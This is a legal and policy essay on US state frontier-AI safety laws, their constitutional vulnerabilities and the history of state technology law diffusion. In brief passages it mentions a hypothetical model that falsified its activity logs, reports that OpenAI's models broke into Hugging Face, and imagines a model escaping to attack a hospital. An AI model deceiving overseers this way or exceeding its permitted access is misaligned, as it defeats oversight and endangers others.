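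At oral argument in January, the judges asked where to draw the line between standardized factual data and narrative that requires judgment, according to FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument*. The outcome roughly follows that line. A company can measure the fuel it burns, but it has to estimate its customers' emissions and judge how climate change will affect its business.

The frontier-model laws ask for both kinds of statement.

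| Disclosure | Mostly fact or judgment? | Closest ruling | Risk in the Ninth Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended uses and restrictions | Fact | AB 2013 (appeal pending) | Low |
| Incident report | Mostly fact | Companies' own emissions | Low |
| Safety framework | A company's procedures, plus its view of what is dangerous | Between *Zauderer* and *X Corp.* | Moderate |
| Summary of catastrophic-risk assessments | Judgment | Climate-risk reports | High |
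| Published audit report (Illinois only) | An outsider's finding on compliance | None close | Moderate |

An incident report gives a date and a short description of what happened, but the rule on deceptive models also requires some judgment. Larkfield, the invented company whose model falsified its activity logs, has to report the deception only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. If Larkfield thought it didn't, a state that required the report would in effect be demanding an admission. A court would probably still treat the report itself as factual.

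Safety frameworks are harder to classify. SB 53 requires a company to describe how it tests its models and what it does about the results, which are facts about its own conduct. The company also chooses its own thresholds, so California isn't dictating a view of how much risk is acceptable. But the company must explain how it decides that a capability is dangerous, using the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyer would argue that *X Corp.* forbids this requirement.

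California would answer that *X Corp.* was about how a company treats its users' political speech, while a framework is about product safety. Whether a model can help someone make a nerve agent is closer to a fact about a chemical than to an opinion about hate speech. This is a good answer for the parts of a framework that describe tests and security measures, but a weaker one for the parts that explain why the company considers a risk acceptable.

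The risk summaries are the most vulnerable to a legal challenge. They closely resemble the climate-risk reports, since both laws require a large company to assess an uncertain future harm and publish the result. People also disagree about AI catastrophe at least as much as they do about climate risk. A challenger would quote the leaked draft of Trump's order to show that the subject is controversial.

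California's best defense of the summaries is the size of the harm. Climate-risk reports mainly inform investors, while SB 53 is about incidents that could kill more than 50 people. Preventing those deaths is surely a compelling interest. The state would also have to show that a narrower requirement could not protect the public, and a judge might ask why companies could not publish their test results without giving an opinion of the results. SB 53 allows a company to report that it found no serious risk, but this may not be enough, since the First Amendment also protects people who would rather not give an opinion.

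If the Ninth Circuit struck down SB 53's requirement for risk summaries, the rest of the law could survive. The court removed one part of SB 253 and left the others in place. California would still receive incident reports, and the public could still read the frameworks. The decision would not bind the courts that hear cases about the New York and Illinois laws, though judges there would read it carefully.

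### Effects outside the state

A developer could also argue that the dormant Commerce Clause bars Illinois from regulating a model that a San Francisco company trains in a Texas data center. The main obstacle is *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California bars the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in cramped pens. It buys almost all its pork from other states, so farmers in places like Iowa bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state law is invalid if its practical effect is to control business elsewhere. All nine justices rejected that as a general rule.

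The justices were far more divided on the producers' other argument, that the law's burden on commerce exceeded its benefits, and rejected it 5–4. Three justices in the majority thought judges cannot weigh the welfare of pigs against dollars. The other two accepted that courts can weigh such things but thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden. The four dissenters would have let the claim go ahead. Six justices therefore supported keeping the balancing test, so Bullock's view that *Ross* largely confined the doctrine to laws favoring local businesses is a little optimistic for the states.

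Even so, the test would be hard to use against a disclosure law. The pork producers estimated that farmers' costs would rise by 9.2% and still lost. For a frontier developer with $500 million in revenue, 9.2% of revenue would be $46 million a year. Writing a framework, filing reports and paying an auditor should cost far less. The benefit to be weighed against that cost is the prevention of mass casualties, which a judge would hesitate to call small. The district court also dismissed the Commerce Clause claims against California's climate disclosure laws early, leaving only the speech claim, according to Foley & Lardner's *Ninth Circuit Stays Enforcement of California Climate Disclosure Law SB 261*.

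The best recent precedent for a challenger is the Eighth Circuit's June 2025 decision on a Minnesota law that limited price increases on generic drugs. The court held that the law probably violated the dormant Commerce Clause by regulating sales "wholly outside of Minnesota" (Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Court Upholds Pause on Minnesota Generic Drug Law* (2025)). *Ross* did not prevent that result because it concerned California's regulation of pork sold in California, whereas a state that sets the price of a sale between two companies elsewhere is regulating the out-of-state sale itself.

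Most duties under the frontier-model laws are on the safe side of this distinction, at least for a company that offers its model in the state. The quarterly summaries of risk from internal use are less clearly safe. If a Texas company used an unreleased model only in its Austin office, California would be demanding a report about activity entirely in Texas. California could reply that a model that escaped from Austin could attack a hospital in Fresno, and that the company does business with Californians. That reply is persuasive if the company has California customers, but much less so if it has none.

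The proposed shutdown power would be much more vulnerable. If a developer could not switch off a model for Californians alone, a judge could reasonably compare California's order to one state setting a drug's price in another.

Developers can sometimes limit a state's rule to that state. Ticong (2026) reported in *Minnesota's AI 'Nudification' Law Already Changed Grok* that Grok had changed in Minnesota before Frank ruled. xAI had told the court that it would suspend features for users there. The more easily companies can confine their changes to one state, the weaker their argument that the state is governing the whole country. Companies can't confine a published framework in this way, but people in other states lose nothing by being able to read it.

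### Why nobody has sued over a frontier-model law

There is no public sign that anyone, including the Justice Department's AI Litigation Task Force, has challenged SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315 in court. Eleven months after the task force began, the department's only known actions are joining xAI's suit in Colorado and filing a statement in Minnesota, in each case after a company had sued.

The department could sue California by itself on preemption or interstate commerce, where its arguments are weak. It would probably need a developer to sue first for its stronger argument, that the required risk summaries are compelled speech. The federal government can sue a state for interfering with federal law, but the speech rights belong to developers. In *United States v. City of Philadelphia* (1980), a federal appeals court held that the attorney general has no general power to sue over violations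 of other people's constitutional rights. A 1964 civil rights statute lets the department join equal-protection suits over race, religion or sex, which would fit the Colorado case, but it does not cover compelled speech.

The developers have not volunteered to challenge these laws, and some support them. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it, and OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law after OpenAI's own models broke into Hugging Face. A company that has publicly asked for a legal duty would look foolish calling it unconstitutional a few months later.

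Public support doesn't explain why xAI, which sued three states in seven months, has not challenged SB 53. The most likely reason is cost. Minnesota's law threatened large fines and forced xAI to change its product, while the company's cursory framework is enough to comply with SB 53. This is reassuring for the current laws, but if California sets minimum standards for frameworks or requires testing by outside experts, compliance will cost more and companies will have more reason to sue.

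Timing may also matter, because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect and developers do not yet have to comply with them. Trade groups, which can sue without exposing any one company to bad publicity, may also be waiting for the Ninth Circuit to decide the AB 2013 appeal. A ruling for xAI would give them an argument they could reuse against SB 53.

But waiting to sue makes an emergency injunction harder to get. Frank counted a three-month delay against xAI, and a 16-month delay defeated the challenge to Minnesota's deepfake law. By early December 2026, five months had passed since Pritzker signed the Illinois law, eight since Hochul signed New York's and 14 since Newsom signed SB 53. A company that has complied with SB 53 all year would struggle to persuade a judge that it cannot wait for a trial. It could still win at trial, but it would have to keep publishing and reporting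 until then.

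## How state technology laws have spread and been displaced

No court has struck down a frontier-model law, so the future of these laws depends heavily on whether other states copy them and whether Congress replaces them. Both have happened to earlier technology laws. Every state eventually followed California's 2002 data-breach law with its own, while Congress overrode California's 2003 junk-email law before that law's main rule took effect. Political scientists call the spread of a law from one state to others policy diffusion and have studied its causes for more than 50 years.

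### How researchers study the spread of laws

One early study, Jack Walker's *The Diffusion of Innovations among the American States* (1969), scored each state by how early it had adopted 88 policies. New York, Massachusetts and California scored highest, and larger, richer and more industrial states generally adopted sooner. Such scores show which states led, but not whether the others followed them or would have passed the same laws anyway.

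Frances Stokes Berry and William Berry (1990) addressed this with an event-history model of state lotteries. The model treats each state without a lottery as one observation per year, and drops the state once it adopts one. It then estimates *h*, the chance that a state without the law will pass it that year. A common version of the model is:

log(*h* / (1 − *h*)) = *a* + *bN* + *cX*

Here *N* is the number of neighboring states that already have the law, *X* is a trait of the state itself, such as its fiscal health, and *a*, *b* and *c* are numbers estimated from the data. Suppose a state with no adopting neighbors has a 5% chance of passing the law in a given year, and each adopting neighbor multiplies the odds by 1.5. With two adopting neighbors, the chance rises to about 11%. Berry and Berry found that neighbors mattered, as did conditions within the state, including weak finances and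 an approaching election.

A neighbor effect can have several causes. A state might have noticed that the lottery next door raised money, or it might have wanted to stop its own residents from crossing the border to buy tickets. Charles Shipan and Craig Volden (2008) tried to separate such causes in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, using antismoking rules in the 675 largest American cities from 1975 to 2000. They tested four mechanisms:

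- Learning, in which officials judge how a policy has worked elsewhere. The measure was how widely other cities in the same state had adopted the rule.
- Imitation, in which officials copy a government they want to resemble. The measure was whether the nearest larger city had the rule.
- Competition, in which officials worry about losing business, for example if smokers would eat in the next town.
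- Coercion, which in this research means any pressure from another government, a much looser idea than the legal test in *NFIB*. The measure was state law on smoking.

They found evidence for all four. Imitation faded quickly, and larger cities were less prone to it.

These measures are indirect, however. If a city adopts a rule after many others have, its officials may have studied the results or just noticed a trend, and the adoption date does not show which. These models also cannot easily distinguish states that influence one another from states that respond to the same lobbying group or scandal. Volden, Michael Ting and Daniel Carpenter showed in a 2008 formal model that states that ignore one another can produce much the same pattern of adoptions. Most of these studies also record only whether a state passed a law, so they count a weak copy the same as a strong one.

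There are only three frontier-model laws, so an event-history model would have almost no data to work with. The best evidence comes from bill texts, dates and legislators' stated reasons.

### Breach notification reached every state

In 2002, California passed the first data-breach notification law, which required companies that lost control of residents' personal data to tell them. It took effect in July 2003, and no other state followed for almost two years. In February 2005, the data broker ChoicePoint disclosed that criminals posing as customers had obtained personal files on about 145,000 people. It had at first notified only about 35,000 Californians, because no other state required notice. Legislators elsewhere could now show voters what protection they lacked, and about 20 states passed laws that year. South Dakota and Alabama were the last states to pass one, in March 2018.

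Congress repeatedly considered national data breach bills but never passed a general one. State laws differed in their deadlines and definitions, but a company could usually comply by applying the strictest rules to everyone. Because the differences were only an inconvenience, industry could accept having no federal law if the alternative was a strict one.

Data breach disclosure laws seem to have reduced identity theft. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti, 2011) used consumer complaints to the FTC from 2002 to 2009 to compare changes in states that had adopted a law with changes in states that had not yet. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by 6.1% on average. An earlier version of the study, with fewer years of data, found no statistically significant effect. More than 40 states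 had already passed a law by then, so most legislatures cannot have had good evidence that the laws worked when they passed them.

Nobody will be able to repeat this study for frontier-model laws. Romanosky and his colleagues needed states without a law as a comparison, but a developer that improves its safety practices because of SB 53 improves them for users in Alabama as well. Legislators therefore cannot use the method economists used for breach notices to learn whether these laws prevent harm. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a think-tank comparison of state and international rules, describes the states as "laboratories of democracy". That is true of drafting and politics, where a state can discover which duties companies will accept and which definitions fail, but much less true of measuring a law's effects.

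### Privacy laws spread in a weaker form

California passed the first comprehensive consumer privacy law in June 2018. Virginia followed in 2021, and by the end of 2024 there were 19 such laws, or 20 with Florida's narrower one. No state passed one in 2025. *Five AI trends in the 2026 US state legislative session* (Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), written for a privacy professionals' association, reported that new bills were advancing in Maine, Massachusetts and Oklahoma early in 2026. The total in December 2026 is therefore at least 19 and probably a little higher.

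Most of these states copied Virginia, whose law was easier on companies than California's. California has a dedicated privacy agency and lets people sue over some data breaches, while the Virginia model leaves enforcement to the attorney general and rules out private suits. Industry helped spread that version. Reuters reported in 2021 that an Amazon lobbyist had given the Virginia bill's sponsor an early draft. Legislators elsewhere who wanted to act on privacy could then copy the milder law and meet little resistance.

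The copies have not all grown weaker. Maryland's 2024 law limits how much data a company may collect. GovTech's *Massachusetts House Approves Data Privacy Protections* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Massachusetts House approved a bill that would bar companies from collecting more data than they need. The bill still had to be reconciled with the Senate's version.

No other state has copied the central feature of Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008, its broad right to sue. The act requires companies to get consent before collecting fingerprints or face scans, and lets people sue for $1,000 per negligent violation or $5,000 per reckless or intentional one. Facebook paid $650 million to settle one case. Texas and Washington passed biometric laws in 2009 and 2017 but left enforcement to the state. Illinois cut back the damages under its own law in 2024.

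Although no other state had really followed Illinois, the law had effects far outside the state. In 2022 Clearview AI, which sells face recognition built on billions of online photos, settled a suit under the act by agreeing not to sell access to its database to most private companies in the country.

Neither New York nor Illinois lets people sue under its frontier-model law. Companies fought private lawsuits harder than any other feature of privacy and biometrics laws, so omitting them makes the frontier-model laws easier for other states to copy. It also gives companies less to fear from violating the laws.

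### When Congress stepped in

By 2003, more than 30 states had laws on commercial email. That September, California passed the strictest, which from January 1, 2004 would have banned marketing emails sent without the recipient's consent and let recipients sue for $1,000 per message. Marketers and internet companies wanted a single national rule before the law took effect. Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act, and President George W. Bush signed it on December 16, 12 weeks after California's governor signed the state law.

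The federal CAN-SPAM Act of 2003 let companies send marketing email until the recipient told them to stop. It displaced most state rules on commercial email, including a California law requiring the recipient's consent that had not yet taken effect, but left in place state bans on falsity and deception. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers could sue under the act, but ordinary recipients could not.

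In 2014, Vermont passed a law requiring labels on genetically engineered food from July 1, 2016. Connecticut and Maine had passed similar laws but made them depend on other states acting too, so Vermont, with about 0.2% of the country's population, was the only state requiring labels. Food companies sued but failed to get an injunction. Several of the largest, including Campbell's and General Mills, then announced that they would label their products nationally because separate packaging for Vermont was impractical.

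Congress passed a replacement within weeks of the deadline, and President Barack Obama signed it on July 29, 2016. The law displaced state labeling laws at once, but companies did not have to comply with the federal standard until January 1, 2022, so consumers had no state or federal right to the label for almost five and a half years. The federal law also let companies use a scannable code instead of words on the package.

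Cars differ because California needs federal permission to set emission standards for new vehicles. In 1967, Congress barred states from setting such standards but allowed California to apply for waivers. Since 1977, Congress has also let other states adopt California's standards if they copy them exactly. By 2025, 11 other states and Washington, D.C., had adopted California's rule requiring all new cars to be zero-emission or plug-in hybrids by 2035.

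The Environmental Protection Agency approved a waiver for that rule in December 2024, weeks before Trump returned to office. The new Congress revoked it, along with two waivers for trucks, using the Congressional Review Act, which lets a simple majority in each chamber cancel a recent agency rule. The Senate's parliamentarian and the Government Accountability Office had both concluded that the waivers were not rules under the act. Trump signed the resolutions on June 12, 2025, and California and ten other states sued the same day. Congress did not replace California's standard with a new one, so the existing federal emission rules applied.

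| State law | Followers | What led to federal action | What replaced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach notification (California, 2002) | All 50 states by 2018 | No general federal law | Still in force |
| Comprehensive privacy (California, 2018) | At least 18 other states | No general federal law | Still in force |
| Biometric privacy (Illinois, 2008) | Two states, without private suits | No federal law | Still in force, with lower damages |
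| Consent for marketing email (California, 2003) | More than 30 states had other email laws | Strict rule about to take effect | A right to opt out, from January 2004 |
| Labels on engineered food (Vermont, 2014) | Two, neither in effect | Companies relabeling nationally | Federal labels, required from 2022 |
| Zero-emission cars (California, 2022) | 11 states and D.C. | Change of party control and a new waiver | Existing federal rules |

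The number of states that copy a law does not predict whether Congress will override it. All fifty states have kept their data-breach laws, while Vermont lost a food-labeling law that no other state was enforcing. Cost and timing fit the record better. Congress overrode the state email and food laws when a strict rule was about to bind companies nationwide and those companies preferred a milder federal law. In both cases, the federal rules were uniform and weaker than the state rules they replaced.

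Like Vermont's labeling law, frontier-model laws have national reach, but so far they cost developers little, and some of the largest developers support them. The November proposals from Newsom's administration would be much more likely to lead companies to ask Congress to override state law. The car precedent is a limited threat to SB 53 because the law does not depend on a federal waiver. Congress therefore cannot use the Congressional Review Act against it and would have to pass an ordinary statute.

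### From SB 1047 to SB 53

SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's earlier bill, would have gone well beyond disclosure. It would have imposed testing, audit and shutdown requirements on developers, and duties on companies that rent out computing power. Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024, arguing that it singled out models by size and cost without considering how risky their uses were. He asked a group of experts for a better approach.

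Their report came out in June 2025 and favored transparency. On July 9, Wiener rewrote SB 53, until then a narrower bill, to follow the report (Senator Scott Wiener, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). That version required outside audits, but the legislature had removed the requirement by September, according to CSIS. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the bill's weakening to lobbying by the technology industry. Newsom signed SB 53 exactly a year after his veto.

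By the time Wiener expanded his California bill, the New York legislature had already passed the RAISE Act, and Republican State Representative Sarah Lightner had introduced a bill in Michigan. The New York bill would have barred companies from releasing models that posed certain risks, as Carnegie Endowment (2025) described it at the time. New York therefore did not start by copying California, but adopted California's text later, through its governor.

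Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it. *The new frontier* reports that New York and California had disagreed over definitions, duties and penalties until then. The amendment, introduced in January and signed in March, brought New York "neatly into alignment with California". Botero and Zweifel-Keegan, who wrote the paper, call this a fast example of the Sacramento effect, the pull of California's rules on other states.

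Illinois legislators considered several bills in 2026, including one that would have required a special plan for protecting children and two that would have exempted safety incident reports from the state's open-records law. They chose SB 315, which took most of its text from California and New York and restored the audit requirement that both states had dropped. The Illinois House passed it unanimously on May 27 (Varona, 2026, *Illinois Nears Frontier AI Safety Law With Audit Mandate*).

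CSIS concludes that the most demanding proposals failed while those close to industry practice became law. That was a fair account of 2024 and 2025, but Illinois, the third state to act, then passed the strictest law, whereas privacy laws had become weaker as they spread from state to state.

### The bills that did not pass

In February 2026 Utah looked like a plausible third state for frontier AI safety law. Its legislature had been early to regulate generative AI, and Doug Fiefia, a Republican, had a bill requiring large developers to publish safety and child-protection plans. On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent legislators a memo against the bill. The memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026), made its full argument in one sentence, calling the measure "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration’s AI Agenda".

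Days later the House majority leader moved to set the bill aside, and it never got a final vote, according to Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026). The House speaker said legislators would keep studying it. In Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026), a local advocate said the memo had created enough confusion to "doom" the bill. More than 50 Republican legislators from 22 states then wrote to Trump on March 3 asking him to ease the pressure, according to Mintz's *White House Announces Ratepayer Protection Pledge* (2026). They pointed to the exceptions in his order.

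Tennessee provides the clearest evidence of federal influence. State Senator Ken Yager's bill covered both frontier models and chatbots, and he was still promoting that version to a committee on March 24 (MultiState's *Trump Administration Uses Federal Preemption to Block State AI Laws*). On April 7, after a phone call that morning, he told another committee that "this bill was amended at the suggestion of the White House". He said the bill no longer regulated a company just for being a frontier developer, "only chatbots" (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The House passed its version on April 16, and the Senate received it four days later, which is the last action listed in LegiScan's *TN HB1898* (2026).

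Nebraska's bill had the same outcome after White House officials contacted legislators there. In Michigan, Lightner's bill passed one House committee in September 2025 and went to another, but LegiPlex (2025) lists no floor vote. The bill is very likely dead because the Michigan House's window for advancing its own bills effectively closed in the first week of December 2026 (Begay and Jackson, 2026, *Michigan House closes out key bill-passing window*).

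| State | Bill | White House intervention reported | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | SB 315 | No | Signed in July |
| Connecticut | SB 5 | No | Signed, with whistleblower rules only |
| Massachusetts | S. 2630, then part of an economic development bill | No | Passed the Senate; no sign of enactment |
| Michigan | HB 4668 | No | No floor vote recorded |
| Nebraska | LB 1083 | Yes | Cut down to chatbots |
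| Tennessee | SB 2171 and HB 1898 | Yes | Cut down to chatbots |
| Utah | HB 286 | Yes | Set aside without a final vote |

Massachusetts came closest to becoming the fourth state with such a law. Its stand-alone bill reproduced California's text, and a Braintree representative proposed a House amendment adding a chapter with the same title as California's act (Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*). In July 2026 the Senate instead put AI rules into a $575 million economic development bill, which then went into negotiations with the House (Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill*, 2026).

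An amendment offered by Senator Rush would have made the Massachusetts rules the toughest in the country. The text (Massachusetts Legislature, 2026) calls for a public risk report every 180 days, an annual audit, and an outside evaluation of the models at least every 120 days. The evaluators would also have to assess whether a model can automate AI research. Healy (2026) explained in *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore* that new legislative rules let negotiators bring bills back after that date, so the delay did not end the bill's chances. But on November 10, Ziosi and colleagues listed only New York and Illinois as states that SB 53 had inspired.

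Connecticut adopted the least controversial part. Since October 1, 2026, frontier developers there may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risk, and larger ones must set up anonymous reporting channels by January. Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* notes that the state requires no safety plans or transparency reports.

### Which mechanism fits

The evidence most directly supports imitation. New York rewrote a law it had already passed to match California's, and Massachusetts legislators reproduced California's text. States had no results to learn from. Hochul made her deal before SB 53 had taken effect, and Pritzker signed the Illinois law six months before California was due to publish its first summary of incident reports. But legislators may have learned from SB 53 that a governor who had vetoed one AI safety bill would sign a milder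 one, and that the leading developers would tolerate it.

Some similarities between state bills look like imitation but have a common source. Andrew Doris, an analyst at the nonprofit Secure AI Project, testified for the Nebraska bill (Unicameral Update) and presented the Tennessee bill to that state's AI council (StateScoop). A witness named Doris, very likely the same person, spoke at the Michigan hearing covered by MIRS's *What Guardrails Are Needed For AI*. CSIS notes that Anthropic also published its own transparency proposal in 2025, while legislators were debating these bills, and explicitly offered it as a model for them. If Nebraska's bill resembled California's because the same people had advised on both, Nebraska was not really following California, and a count of adoptions would wrongly suggest that it was.

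There is little sign of competition between states. California, New York and Illinois do not border one another, and a developer with customers in those states cannot escape their laws by moving to Nevada. A legislature therefore has less reason to fear driving companies away than it would with a tax, though it could still worry that they will build offices and data centers elsewhere.

Federal pressure best explains where the laws stopped spreading. The White House intervened against three of the seven bills in the table, and all three lost their frontier-model rules. This is a small sample, and the White House presumably chose states where Republican leaders would listen. Most bills also die without federal intervention, as Michigan's probably did. But Yager publicly described the cause himself, which is better evidence than a statistical model usually provides.

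This pressure worked through party loyalty and the few people who decide which bills get a vote, without needing a court or a grant. Brad Carson, who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, asked in Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns* whether "people who occupy those choke points" would be intimidated. In Florida, the House speaker refused to bring up an AI bill backed by the state's Republican governor and said he shared the White House's view. The same method is much less effective on Democratic leaders in California, New York or Illinois.

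A major incident could change the pattern, as the ChoicePoint breach did for data breach laws in 2005. The Hugging Face break-in came in late July 2026, after most legislatures had finished for the year, so most states will have their first chance to respond in the sessions that open in January 2027.

### Whether more states are needed

Breach notification laws had to spread to protect everyone, because each state's law protected mainly its own residents. When ChoicePoint disclosed a data breach in 2005, it at first notified only Californians, because only California required notice. Frontier-model laws have less need to spread, because only a few companies train these models and almost all of them want customers in California. Once a company has published its safety framework on its website, the public learns almost nothing more when another state requires the same framework.

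Additional states matter for other reasons. If only one state has a law, its governor can give it up by signing a grant agreement, as with net neutrality. A second state can also require something the first doesn't, as Illinois did with audits. One more large state with a better law is therefore worth more than ten small states with the same law. The exception is in Congress, where the 20 senators from ten states with their own AI laws might defend those laws against preemption, compared with only two from California.

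The spread of state laws can also make compliance harder. If five states each add their own evaluation schedule, as the Massachusetts amendment would have done, a company could face five sets of outside evaluators on different calendars. The complaint about a patchwork would then be true, and developers that now tolerate state law would have a reason to ask Congress for relief.

### The California effect and the laws nobody remembers

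Supporters of state action often rely on the California effect, a term the political scientist David Vogel introduced in *Trading Up* (1995). A large, rich market sets a strict rule, companies comply to keep selling there, and the rule becomes the standard elsewhere. The argument combines the claim that companies will follow the rule everywhere with the claim that other governments will copy it.

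The first claim holds when a company cannot cheaply make a separate version for one state. It holds for published safety frameworks, and it held for Vermont's food labels even though Vermont is a very small market. It fails for confidential incident reports and for products that a company can divide by state, as xAI did with Grok in Minnesota.

The second claim is much weaker than the famous examples suggest, because people remember the laws that spread. Nearly every discussion of state leadership mentions breach notification. Fewer mention that other states have largely declined to copy California's Proposition 65, a 1986 ballot measure that requires warnings about toxic chemicals. Researchers have made the same mistake. Walker included a policy among his 88 only if at least 20 states had adopted it, so his data could not contain a law that failed to spread. *Policy Diffusion and the Pro-innovation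 Bias* (Karch et al., 2016) compared widely and rarely adopted interstate compacts and found that studying only the widely adopted ones exaggerates the influence of neighboring states.

A fairer test counts all the attempts. Botero and Zweifel-Keegan named six states with bills on catastrophic risk in early 2026, and by December Illinois was the only one that had certainly enacted a full frontier-model law. That is a poor record compared with breach notification laws after 2005, but it is no worse than the record of those laws in their first two years, when no other state followed California.
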